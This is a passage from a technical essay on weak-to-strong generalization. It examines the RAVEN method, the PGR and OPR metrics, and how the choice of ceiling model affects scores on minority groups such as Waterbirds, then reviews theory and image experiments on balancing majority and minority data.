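| Camelyon17 (tissue scans) | The hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% (PGR 2%) | 73.7% (PGR 21%) | 97.9% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | The time period | 26.2% | 25.7% (PGR −1%) | 29.5% (PGR 10%) | 59.7% |

RAVEN replaces the single supervisor with several that differ only in their random seed. These supervisors score about the same on familiar data but vary a lot on new data, so it helps to find out which ones to trust. The student first trains on the "easy" examples, where all the supervisors give the same answer, and each supervisor's label counts equally. It then trains on all the examples, and each step also adjusts how much each supervisor's label counts. A supervisor's labels count more when they fit the student's current predictions. This adjustment uses no true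 labels, yet in most cases the supervisor whose labels ended up counting most was the most accurate one on the new data.

RAVEN did better than every rival method on the shifted image, text and preference tasks. The paper's headline figures are relative increases in PGR, which sound larger than the changes in accuracy. On images, the 55% improvement is a rise in average PGR from 10.4%, for a plain average of three supervisors, to 16.1% for RAVEN, while accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

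On Amazon product reviews by reviewers absent from the supervisor's training data, RAVEN raised the PGR of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 11% to 75%. Its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 71.1%. The supervisor's accuracy was 68.2% and the ceiling was 72.2%. On ImageNet-C, RAVEN cut the number of negative PGRs from 14 to 2, but 13 of the 19 PGRs with RAVEN were between 0 and 3%.

They also trained chat models on preference labels. The supervisors learned from judgements of which reply was more helpful, then labelled pairs of replies for harmlessness. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the students' replies, and the PGR in these win rates was 22% with plain training and 59% with RAVEN. Here the shift did little harm to plain training, which had a PGR of 23% when the supervisors learned from harmlessness judgements instead. The comparison is not clean, though, because the shifted version had three times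 as many training examples.

When there are several supervisors, the researcher must choose which accuracy to subtract in the numerator of PGR. Jeon and colleagues subtract the supervisors' mean accuracy. On iWildCam the supervisors' accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so the best of three will often be well above the mean. A student that only matched the best supervisor would then get a positive PGR. That score may be reasonable, since the student found the best supervisor without true labels, but it isn't evidence that the student can do anything its supervisors can't.

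They don't report a worst-subgroup score for any dataset in their main results. They report accuracy over all test examples for the classification tasks and win rates for the preference tasks. They describe the Amazon reviews as having a shift between subpopulations as well as between domains, and they could have used individual reviewers or camera locations as groups. The closest they come is a table by corruption type, but each of its rows is still an average over all kinds of pictures.

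This matters for RAVEN in particular, since it can only choose among the supervisors it has. If every supervisor has learned to label birds by their background, they will all give a waterbird on land the same wrong label. Because they agree, the picture counts as easy, and the student trains on it first. The experiments don't test this case, so RAVEN could raise average accuracy while strengthening a shared shortcut.

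### A ceiling that fails the minority

The ceiling is meant to show how well the large model can do with correct labels. It may fall far short of that on a minority group, because a model can learn a spurious attribute even from correct labels if the training data are imbalanced. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 95% of the birds appear against a background that matches their type (water or land).

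Sagawa and colleagues measured the effect in 2019 with ResNet50, an image model that had already learned from a general collection of photographs. They compared ordinary training with two methods that use group labels. Upweighting draws training examples from each group equally often. Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss as training proceeds, and lets each example count according to its group's weight. After tuning each method on validation data, they got these results on Waterbirds:

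| Training method | Natural-mix average | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Upweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by almost 28. All three models learned from true labels, so any of them could count as a strong ceiling.

A supervisor might score 40% on the worst group and its student 55%. With a ceiling of 60%, close to what ordinary training achieved, the student gains 15 of 20 possible points, for a PGR of 75%. With a ceiling of 90%, close to group DRO, it gains 15 of 50, for a PGR of 30%. In both cases, the same student gets 45% of the group wrong.

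The choice of ceiling affects the average score in the opposite direction. Suppose the same supervisor has a natural-mix average of 90% and the student 92%. With the ceilings from the table, the PGRs are:

| Ceiling | PGR from natural-mix averages | PGR from worst-group accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29% | 63% |
| Upweighting | 39% | 31% |
| Group DRO | 57% | 29% |

This student seems to do much better on the worst group than on average when compared with the ordinary ceiling, but seems to do much worse when the ceiling is trained with group DRO. A claim that weak supervision mainly helps or mainly neglects the minority could therefore depend entirely on how the researcher trained the ceiling.

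The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training depends heavily on the training settings. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the Waterbirds data, the model scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, it scored 95.7% and 21.3%, and when they trained to convergence with the usual settings, it scored 97.3% and 60.0%. Average accuracy varied by less than 4 points and worst-group accuracy by more than 50. If the model with 6.7% were the ceiling in the example above, it would be 33.3 points below the supervisor, and the formula would give a PGR of −45% for a student that beat the supervisor by 15 points.

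These results are from 2019, but Kim and colleagues found the same problem in a newer model, TabPFN-3, which is pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. The user supplies labelled rows, and the model predicts the label of a new row by weighting each labelled row and adding up the weights for each label.

In a simulation with four groups, a model was given labelled rows that were 90% from the two majority groups, then tested on equal numbers from each group. Its mean group accuracy was about 66%, and its worst-group accuracy was about 31%. The way it weighted the labelled rows may explain this. For a typical majority example, 97% of the weight went to rows from the example's own group, compared with 23% for a typical minority example. Because the data were simulated, the exact figures are weak evidence about photographs or text, but the labels were true and the model was recent.

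Using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned models of 3 million to more than 100 million parameters and found that larger models had better worst-group accuracy only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. With the wrong method, the worst-group accuracy of large models collapsed on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. A larger ceiling model can therefore have higher average accuracy but lower accuracy on the minority group.

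An ordinary ceiling model differs from an ordinary student only in being trained on true labels instead of weak ones, so PGR against that ceiling is the right measure of how much the supervisor's mistakes hurt the student. But a PGR of 100% on the worst group means only that the student is wrong as often as a model trained on true labels, and on Waterbirds that could be more than a third of the time.

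A ceiling trained with group DRO is closer to what the large model can achieve, but its training used group labels that the student did not have. PGR measured against this ceiling combines the effects of weak labels and imbalanced data. It is useful for judging how far the student is from being usable on the minority group.

A related measure leaves accuracy out altogether. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling's, which they call PredGap. It is zero only if the two models agree on essentially every example, so it can tell apart two students with the same average accuracy. Its connection to the student's error is the inequality

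$$\sqrt{\text{Err}_{\text{student}}} \le \sqrt{\text{PredGap}} + \sqrt{\text{Err}_{\text{ceiling}}} ,$$

where Err is the mean squared error against the true labels. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, PredGap is almost the same as the student's error. Xue and colleagues find that plausible for a superhuman model that receives true labels. On a minority group in imbalanced data, the ceiling's error can be the larger term, and a PredGap near zero may mean that the student has learned the same shortcut as the ceiling.

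Researchers also differ on which true labels the ceiling gets. Xue et al. and Jeon et al. both train it on the student's examples with their true labels. Dong, Li et al. (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, add the supervisor's labelled examples. The extra data probably make little difference when the student's set is much larger and both sets have the same mix, but they can matter a lot if the mixes differ. Suppose the supervisor has 1,000 labelled examples, 30% of them from the minority, and the student has 4,000, 5% of them from the minority. The ceiling then trains on 200 minority examples without the supervisor's data and 500 with it.

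### The strong model trained on the few true labels

The supervisor's training set contains true labels, and nothing in the experiment prevents a researcher from training the large model on them directly. Dong and colleagues call the result the strong baseline. It has much less data than the student, but its labels are right. They compare the two with the outperforming ratio (OPR):

$$\text{OPR} = \frac{\text{ER}(\text{strong baseline})}{\text{ER}(\text{strong student})}$$

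Here ER is the excess risk, the expected squared difference between a model's prediction and the true value without label noise. An OPR above 1 means the student is more accurate than the baseline. If it is below 1, training the large model on the few true labels gives a better result with less computation, since it skips the supervisor.

PGR can't answer this question, because the baseline doesn't enter into it. A student can recover much of the gap and still be a waste of effort. The theory of Dong and colleagues makes it possible to work out an example. They treat fine-tuning as linear regression on features that the models have already learned, and show that noise in the labelled data causes most of the error when both models can represent the task well. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise, $n$ the number of true labels and $N$ the number of weak labels. The supervisor uses $d_w$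 feature directions and the strong model $d_s$, and $k$ measures how much the two sets overlap. When the features follow a normal distribution, the noise contributes

$$\text{student: } \left(k + (d_w - k)\,\frac{d_s}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}, \qquad \text{baseline: } d_s\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_s-1} .$$

The student inherits the supervisor's errors in the directions the two models share. In the supervisor's other directions, the errors act like random noise in the student's training and average out as $N$ grows.

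The next table uses the dimensions from their simulations, $d_s = 100$ and $d_w = 200$, with illustrative values of $n = 400$ and $N = 1{,}000$. Errors are in units of $\sigma^2$ and include only the part due to noise.

| Overlap | Supervisor | Student | Baseline | Ceiling | PGR | OPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 92% | 2.3 |
| 90 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 53% | 0.66 |

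In the second row the student looks successful because it halves its supervisor's error and has a PGR of 53%, but the baseline's error is a third lower than the student's. Dong and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with an overlap of 90, where the student beat its supervisor but not the baseline. With an overlap of 10, the student beat both when there were a moderate number of true labels and enough weak ones. The baseline eventually overtook the student as the number of true labels grew, because true labels help the baseline directly.

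Excess risk is a measure for regression, but the same ratio works with error rates, and a researcher can compute it for each group. Suppose the large model in Example A, trained on the supervisor's true labels, scores 96% on the majority and 50% on the minority:

| Error rate | Baseline | Student | OPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Minority | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Natural mix (5% minority) | 6.3% | 5.4% | 1.17 |
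| Equal shares | 27% | 36% | 0.75 |

Weak supervision beats the baseline on the natural mix but does worse than the baseline on the minority. OPR depends on the test mix, as PGR does, and it can exaggerate small differences when the student makes few mistakes. For example, the majority's OPR of 2.0 comes from a difference of two points, while the minority's 0.71 comes from a difference of twenty.

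How much the baseline matters depends on why someone runs the experiment. For a company with a few thousand expert labels and millions of unlabelled examples, the baseline is the obvious alternative, and an OPR below 1 is enough reason to choose it. The baseline matters less in the analogy of Burns and colleagues, where the supervisor stands for a human. People don't usually have a separate store of true labels to give the stronger model in place of their own judgements, so a low OPR doesn't count against the analogy.

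A large model trained on the source data's true labels would be an especially informative baseline under a domain shift. The main tables of Jeon and colleagues compare the students with the supervisors and the ceiling but omit this baseline. It would have no more training data from the new hospital or the new cameras than the supervisor, but it would have much better features and no wrong labels. It could well beat a student that scores 47% on iWildCam after learning from a supervisor that scores 44%.

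## What theory predicts for majority and minority groups

The regression theory of Dong and colleagues treats all examples alike, so it can't show which examples benefit when a student outperforms its supervisor. Liu and colleagues extended it to a population with a majority and a minority group, and derived each model's error on any mix of the two. Their formulas include the minority's share of the labelled, unlabelled and test data, so they can be used to predict when the average score and the minority's score should agree.

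### A core feature and a group feature

Every example in the theoretical model has two features. The core feature is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, and the true answer is a fixed weighted sum of them plus random noise. The group feature has no effect on the answer. Its mean is zero for majority examples and nonzero for minority examples. The weights are the same in both groups, so a model with exactly the right weights would do equally well on both.

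Liu and colleagues illustrate this with cows and camels. The core feature describes the animal, and the group feature describes whether the background is typical for it (pasture for a cow, desert for a camel). A large model that learned during pretraining where these animals live can represent "typical" in a few numbers. A smaller model without that knowledge needs a less direct representation that takes more numbers.

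Each model compresses the group feature into a summary. Its inputs are the $d$ core numbers and the product of each core number with each number in the summary. If the supervisor's summary has $p_W - 1$ numbers and the student's has $p_S - 1$, the supervisor has $p_W d$ inputs and the student has $p_S d$, with $p_S$ no larger than $p_W$. The products let a model weight the core feature differently in different groups. That is never useful here, and each unnecessary weight makes it easier for the model to fit noise. The supervisor has more of these products than the student, so it makes larger errors with the same amount of data.

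The supervisor and student both train by least squares on fixed inputs, as in the theory of Dong and colleagues. This approximates fine-tuning when it changes a network only slightly. The supervisor fits $n$ noisy true labels, and the student fits the supervisor's predictions on $N$ new examples.

### The risk formulas

Write $\eta_\ell$, $\eta_u$ and $\eta_t$ for the minority shares of the labelled, unlabelled and test data. Setting $\eta_t$ to 0 gives a model's risk on the majority, 1 gives its risk on the minority, and ½ gives its risk on a balanced test set. Risk here is again excess risk. The supervisor's risk is

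$$R_W = \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}\left[\,p_W + (\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\,\frac{\|\mu_W\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right]$$

and the student's is

$$R_S = \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}\left[\,1+\|\Xi\|^2 + \frac{\|(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_W+(\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2} + E\right].$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\sigma^2$ | Variance of the noise in the true labels |
| $d,\ n,\ N$ | Number of core features, true labels and weak labels |
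| $p_W,\ p_S$ | Size of each model's group representation (the length of its summary plus one) |
| $\mu_W,\ \mu_S$ | Difference between the minority's and the majority's average in each model's summary |
| $\sigma_\xi^2$ | Variance of the group feature within a group |
| $\Xi$ | Matrix of overlaps between the two models' summaries |
| $\lVert\Xi\rVert^2$ | Sum of its squared entries, from 0 (nothing in common) to $p_S-1$ (the supervisor's summary contains all of the student's) |
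| $E$ | Error from having only $N$ weak labels |

The last term is

$$E = \frac{d}{N}\left(p_W-1-\|\Xi\|^2\right)\left(p_S+(\eta_t-\eta_u)^2\,\frac{\|\mu_S\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right),$$

and it vanishes when unlabelled examples are plentiful.

If the three shares are equal, the formulas reduce to the result of Dong and colleagues for small $d/n$. The terms with differences between shares are new, and they give the error added by training or testing on different mixes.

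### When the two summaries do not overlap

In the simplest case the summaries have nothing in common, so $\Xi = 0$, and unlabelled data are plentiful. Write $p$ for $p_W$ and $M$ for $\|\mu_W\|^2/\sigma_\xi^2$, the squared distance between the groups divided by the variance within a group. Dropping the common factor $\sigma^2 d/n$ leaves

$$\text{supervisor: } p + (\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 M, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 M .$$

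The squared differences arise for the same reason that the variance of a fitted line grows with the square of the distance from the centre of its data. For the supervisor, that centre is the average group feature of its labelled data, which lies a fraction $\eta_\ell$ of the way from the majority to the minority.

The student has no input that varies with the supervisor's summary, so it can't copy the way the supervisor uses that summary. The best it can do is fit the supervisor's rule averaged over the unlabelled data, which is the rule a fraction $\eta_u$ of the way along. It applies this averaged rule to every test example regardless of group, so the test share does not appear in the student's formula. The averaging also removes the noise from variation within groups, which lowers the first term from $p$ to 1.

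Suppose $p = 2$, $M = 10$ and 10% of the labelled data are minority examples. The supervisor's risk is 2.1 on the majority and 10.1 on the minority. The student's risk depends on the mix of majority and minority examples in the unlabelled data. The ceiling's risk is close to zero because it trains on plentiful true labels, so PGR is approximately the fraction of the supervisor's risk that the student removes.

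| Minority share of unlabelled data | Student's risk on each group | PGR, majority | PGR, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 48% | 89% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 52% | 90% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 33% | 86% |
| 50% | 2.6 | −24% | 74% |

With balanced unlabelled data, the student does worse than its supervisor on the majority and far better on the minority, because it spreads the supervisor's error, which was concentrated on the minority, evenly across both groups. This is the reverse of Example A, where the majority gained and the minority lost. The experiment would look like a failure if accuracy were measured only on majority examples.

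Balancing the unlabelled data is also the worst choice in the table for both groups, even though balancing the training data is the usual first remedy for a spurious attribute. A supervisor that learned from few minority examples labels the minority badly, so adding minority examples to the unlabelled data adds more bad labels. According to the formulas, matching the unlabelled mix to the labelled one is better for both average and minority accuracy. This prediction motivated a retraining method that Liu and colleagues later tested on images.

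When the summaries overlap, the best minority share in the unlabelled data can differ from the share in the labelled data. In simulations with 2,048 core features, 10% minority examples in the labelled data and a balanced test set, the best share rose from 10% to 34% as the squared distance between the groups in the student's summary grew from 0.1 to 10. More overlap also reduced the gain, because the student copied more of the supervisor's noise.

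### A failure case that depends on an error in the proof

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the student fails however many weak labels it gets. The labelled share is 40%, the unlabelled share is 10%, the test set is balanced, and the summaries do not overlap. The formulas then give a risk of $p + 0.01M$ for the supervisor and $1 + 0.09M$ for the student, so the student does worse whenever $M$ exceeds $12.5\,(p-1)$. With $p = 2$ and $M = 20$, the supervisor's risk is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8.

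The risks for each group contradict this. The same formula gives the supervisor a risk of 5.2 on the majority and 9.2 on the minority, and the student 2.8 on both. The student would therefore beat its supervisor on each group but lose to it on an even mix of the two, which is impossible. The supervisor's risk on the even mix should be 7.2, the mean of 5.2 and 9.2, not 2.2. Risk on a mixed test set is a weighted average over the groups, so it must change linearly with each group's share of the test set, but the published formula squares that share.

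The cause is a step in the proof that uses the second moment of the group feature, meaning the average of the feature multiplied by its transpose. If a fraction $\eta$ of examples come from the minority, whose mean is $\mu$, this average is $\sigma_\xi^2 I + \eta\,\mu\mu^\top$. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper has $\eta^2$ in place of $\eta$ for both models, which would be correct if the examples formed a single cloud centred at $\eta\mu$, with no separate groups. The paper reports that its simulations agree with the formulas, as one would expect if the simulated group feature came from such a cloud.

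Repeating the simple case with $\eta$ gives

$$\text{supervisor: } p + \frac{(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)(1-2\eta_\ell)M}{1+\eta_\ell(1-\eta_\ell)M}, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + \frac{(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2M}{1+\eta_\ell(1-\eta_\ell)M}.$$

These versions also assume that the student's summary has the same average in both groups and that true labels far outnumber the supervisor's inputs. The table compares the two versions at $p = 2$.

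| Case | Formulas | Supervisor, majority | Supervisor, minority | Supervisor, even mix | Student, any mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled 10%, unlabelled 50%, $M=10$ | Published | 2.1 | 10.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| | Corrected | 1.6 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Labelled 40%, unlabelled 10%, $M=20$ | Published | 5.2 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| | Corrected | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

With the corrected formulas, the conclusion in the first case still holds. The student loses on the majority and gains a lot on the minority. The student also still does best when the unlabelled mix matches the labelled one. But the failure in the second case disappears, and the student beats its supervisor on a balanced test set whenever neither training share exceeds one half.

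The student can still do worse than the supervisor on a natural-mix average. Suppose that the labelled and test data both have a 10% minority share, the unlabelled data are balanced, and $M$ is 20. The student is then slightly worse on average, with a risk of 2.1 against the supervisor's 2.0, but much better on the worst group, the minority, where its risk is 2.1 against 7.1. The published formulas are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of an effect, at least in this simple case, but not to its size or to the exact point at which a student starts to fail.

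### Equal risk does not mean a successful student

An appendix to the paper considers fairness. Liu and colleagues define group risk disparity as the absolute difference between the student's risk on the majority and its risk on the minority. When the summaries do not overlap, they find that the disparity is proportional to

$$(1-2\eta_u)\,\frac{d}{N}\,(p_W-1)\,\frac{\|\mu_S\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}.$$

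When the summaries do not overlap, the disparity between the groups falls to zero if the unlabelled data are balanced or if there are enough of them, whatever the labelled share. A student can therefore treat both groups alike even if its supervisor was trained on very skewed data. When the summaries overlap, the disparity also depends on the supervisor's labelled share, and a balanced labelled set may not minimize it.

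The error in the second moment matters here too. Even without overlap, a student can pick up the supervisor's group-specific errors if its own summary separates the groups. The last row below gives the corrected result for $p = 2$, $M = 10$ and a 10% labelled share, in the limit where the student can tell the groups apart perfectly. This result holds for any unlabelled mix that contains both groups.

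| Model | Majority risk | Minority risk | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Student that can't tell the groups apart, balanced unlabelled data | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Student that tells the groups apart | 1.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The student with no disparity is worse than its supervisor on the majority. The student with a disparity of 4.2 beats its supervisor on both groups but does not narrow the difference between the groups. Disparity compares one model's performance across groups, whereas the weak-to-strong gain compares two models on the same group, so neither measure can replace the other. Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that a biased supervisor can still hurt a student that counts as fair.

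Disparity can't replace worst-group risk either. It correctly ranks the first student in the table above the second, which has a much higher worst-group risk. But a student with a risk of 9 on both groups would also have zero disparity, and it would be worse than the supervisor on both. The coin-tossing classifier also has zero disparity.

### Errors that more labels would remove

In the model, a supervisor can do badly on a minority only through estimation error, which comes from fitting a limited number of noisy labels. Liu and colleagues prove that a supervisor with unlimited labelled data would be exactly right on every example, even if the data were heavily skewed. A student trained on that supervisor's labels would also be exactly right, so every error in the formulas is estimation error. This error is larger for the minority because it contributes fewer examples.

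A supervisor that labels birds by their background would still be wrong on every minority example if it had ten times as many images with the same mix. A model with poor features for the bird itself might never find a better rule. That can't happen in the theory, because both models have the core feature from the start, and a weighted sum of it gives the right answer in every group. The group feature on its own does not correlate with the answer.

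In the lecture slides *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lei separates two explanations for a student that beats its teacher. The student may have knowledge that its teacher lacks, which lowers approximation error, or it may use the same knowledge more efficiently, which lowers estimation error. The theory of majority and minority groups covers only the second explanation, so it leaves out a student whose better features could let it recognize a waterbird that its teacher can't.

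Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, find that training on weak labels leaves an irreducible error, which extra data does not remove. They find the same for label refinement, in which the strong model improves the labels before training. The two results rest on different assumptions, so they do not contradict each other, but this one is a reason not to assume that a minority's losses will fade as the datasets grow.

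A researcher can check which kind of error a supervisor has by training it on more labelled data with the same mix of groups. Estimation error on the minority should shrink towards zero, while error from a shortcut should stop improving. Another test is to train several supervisors on separate samples of labelled data. In the theory, their errors are independent and average zero, so combining their predictions would remove much of the error. If the supervisors all rely on the background, they would make the same mistakes, and averaging their predictions would change very little.

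The theory also leaves out the order in which a network learns. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on data in which a shortcut gives the right answer for a chosen fraction of examples. Two-layer networks learned the real rule in 77% of random restarts when that fraction was 90%, and in none when it was 50%. The paper proposes that a strong shortcut quickly gets the majority right, after which the misclassified minority examples dominate the training updates, by at least 9 to 1 at the 90% setting. Single-layer networks showed the opposite trend and kept relying on the shortcut as the imbalance grew.

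Such small networks are weak evidence about large pretrained models, but they show that the effect of a given minority share can reverse with network depth. A theory with fixed features and a least-squares solution cannot represent this reversal. Liu and colleagues list training dynamics as future work. If a supervisor learned a shortcut early and kept relying on it, the formulas would give no reason to expect its student to benefit from matching the group mix of the unlabelled data to that of the labelled data.

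## What experiments found when groups were scored separately

Liu and colleagues' formulas apply to models that can represent the right answer from the start. Pretrained image models may not be able to, so the researchers also ran weak-to-strong experiments on photographs and scored the students by both average and worst-group accuracy. The two scores usually moved in the same direction. They differed more in how far they moved, especially on Waterbirds.

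### Ten pairs of models on four datasets

The experiments used five pretrained image models: ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-L, CLIP ViT-B/32, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and MAE ViT-B/16. In each of the ten pairs, the model that was more accurate on the dataset became the student, whatever its size, so the roles could change between datasets. For example, CLIP supervised DINOv2 on Waterbirds, and DINOv2 supervised CLIP on a dataset of faces.

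The researchers froze each pretrained network and trained only its final layer, which turns the network's features into a label. This is close to the theory's assumption of fixed features, so the experiments test the theory under fairly favorable conditions. A student might behave differently if its whole network were trained.

Each dataset has a spurious attribute that almost always goes with the label in the original training set:

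| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Minority share of original training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 5% | 451 per group |
| BFFHQ (faces) | Young or old | Gender | 0.5% | 198 per group |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 250 per group |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% | 90 per class |

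Liu and colleagues built BG-COCO by pasting cats and dogs into photographs of rooms and parks. BFFHQ is the most skewed of the three datasets that have defined groups, with 96 minority images among 19,200.

ImageNet-9 has no worst-group score. Its training images place each object on a background from another image of the same class, and its test images use random backgrounds. Nine object classes and nine background classes would make 81 groups, with only about ten test images in each. Liu and colleagues assign the random-background images a minority share of 50% to match the balanced sets in the other datasets, but this is a convention, since a random background matches the object's class only about one time in nine.

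### Changing the minority share of the unlabelled data

In one series of experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the supervisor on balanced data, with half of the images from minority groups. They then raised the minority share of the student's unlabelled data from zero to 50%, or to 23% on BFFHQ and 40% on ImageNet-9. In the other series, they trained the supervisor on data with the original skew and raised the minority share of the unlabelled data from that level to 50%. The number of unlabelled images stayed constant.

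The theory predicts that the weak-to-strong gain generally shrinks as the two shares move apart. As the unlabelled data become more balanced, the gain should therefore rise with a balanced supervisor and fall with an imbalanced one. The table gives the number of pairs, out of ten, whose gain changed as predicted between the two ends of each series.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, gain rose: average | Balanced supervisor, gain rose: worst group | Imbalanced supervisor, gain fell: average | Imbalanced supervisor, gain fell: worst group |
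|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

The supervisor and the test set stay the same within each series, so a change in the gain is a change in the student's accuracy. The counts therefore show whether the student improved as its unlabelled data changed, not whether it beat its supervisor. Liu and colleagues do report that the gain averaged over all pairs was positive on all four datasets when the supervisor's data and the unlabelled data had the same skew.

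When the supervisor was imbalanced, adding minority images to the student's unlabelled training data surprisingly lowered the student's worst-group accuracy in 22 of 30 cases. Balancing the data to protect the minority would therefore often have harmed it. The likely cause, as in the theory, is that the skewed supervisor mislabels many of the added images.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the balanced supervisor. If each pair moved at random, seven or more of the ten would match the prediction about 17% of the time, and the pairs are not independent because they reuse the same five models. But the prediction held for most pairs on every dataset and by both scores, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

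On the three datasets that have both scores, average accuracy moved as predicted in 52 of 60 cases and worst-group accuracy in 51. These totals can hide cases where only one of the two scores moved as predicted. On Waterbirds with an imbalanced supervisor, average accuracy moved as predicted for seven pairs and worst-group accuracy for eight, so there was at least one such case. Over all 60 cases, the counts imply between 5 and 17 of them.

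Some of the agreement comes from the metric itself, because the "average" here is group-balanced accuracy. If accuracy for waterbirds on land falls 10 points, group-balanced accuracy falls 2.5 points, while accuracy on the natural mix falls about 0.12 points. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the average that most papers report.

The results are also reported as gains, not PGRs, and the two could move in opposite directions. The ceiling model usually trains on the student's images with true labels, so balancing those images would probably improve the ceiling too. Suppose a balanced supervisor scores 70% on the worst group, and balancing the unlabelled data raises the student from 74% to 78% and the ceiling from 78% to 90%. The gain would double from 4 to 8 points, while the PGR would fall from 50% to 40%.

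With an imbalanced supervisor, the student's gain over the supervisor could understate the damage. If the supervisor scores 50% on the worst group, the student falls from 60% to 56%, and the ceiling rises from 65% to 85%, then the gain falls from 10 points to 6, but the PGR falls from 67% to 17%. The PGR falls further because the large model could have learned much more from the balanced images with correct labels.

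### Retraining on the student's most confident examples

Liu and colleagues used these results to design a remedy that needs no group labels. After the usual weak-to-strong training, it adds two steps:

1. **Selection.** Rank the unlabelled images by how confident the student is in its own prediction, and keep the most confident fraction.
2. **Retraining.** Train the student again on the weak labels of those images, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels better than the usual one.

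The loss is the generalized cross-entropy. If the student gives probability $s$ to the weak label, the loss on that image is

$$\frac{1 - s^q}{q},$$

where $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\log s$. The effect of $q$ is easiest to see in how hard each image pulls on the student during training. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, the generalized loss multiplies the pull of each image by $s^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an image whose weak label gets a probability of 90% keeps 93% of its pull, while one whose weak label gets 1% keeps only 4%. The student can therefore largely ignore weak labels that it finds very implausible.

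Liu and colleagues tested the remedy with a balanced supervisor and skewed unlabelled data, and then with a skewed supervisor and balanced unlabelled data. They report relative improvements over plain weak-to-strong training, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% counts as a 20% improvement.

| Dataset | Supervisor's data | Unlabelled data | Improvement in average accuracy | Improvement in worst-group accuracy |
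|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Balanced | Skewed | 6.32% | 10.12% |
| Waterbirds | Skewed | Balanced | 7.72% | 32.15% |
| BFFHQ | Balanced | Skewed | 5.52% | 4.06% |
| BFFHQ | Skewed | Balanced | 3.12% | 3.57% |
| BG-COCO | Balanced | Skewed | 10.51% | 11.76% |
| BG-COCO | Skewed | Balanced | 4.50% | 3.71% |
| ImageNet-9 | Balanced | Skewed | 12.23% | – |
| ImageNet-9 | Skewed | Balanced | 11.23% | – |

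The paper's headline figures, which are the means of the two settings, are 7.02% by average accuracy and 21.14% by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 4.32% and 3.81% on BFFHQ, and 7.50% and 7.73% on BG-COCO. The choice of measure makes a large difference only on Waterbirds and doesn't change the sign on any dataset.

Even the Waterbirds difference is partly due to measuring improvement as a percentage of the starting accuracy. Worst-group accuracy starts lower than average accuracy, so the same gain in points is a larger percentage improvement. For example, a gain of 8 points is a 16% improvement on a worst-group accuracy of 50%, but a 10% improvement on an average accuracy of 80%. The published worst-group improvements are also means over pairs, so a few pairs with very low worst-group accuracy could raise them.

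The same researchers also removed one part of the remedy at a time and reported those results in points. Removing either the selection step or the tolerant loss lowered worst-group accuracy more than average accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the drops were almost equal in the twelfth. The mean drop was 4.1 points in worst-group accuracy and 2.8 points in average accuracy. On Waterbirds with a skewed supervisor, removing the selection step lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points and average accuracy by 4.8. These figures suggest that the remedy helps the worst group more than the average, but by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, well short of the factor of four in the percentages for that Waterbirds setting.

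The remedy beat plain training on average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of pair, dataset and setting. All three failures involved MAE and a skewed supervisor. Two were on BG-COCO, where the average improvement was −3.5% with DINOv2 as the other model and −3.1% with ConvNeXt. The paper breaks down results by pair only for average accuracy, so it is unclear whether the minority also lost accuracy in those cases.

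#### Why dropping minority images helped the minority

With a skewed supervisor and balanced unlabelled data, the images on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority groups, and both models nearly always labelled them correctly. Liu and colleagues kept only 20%, 40% or 60% of the images in this setting to favour majority images. This discarded much of the minority data, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds still rose by 32.15%.

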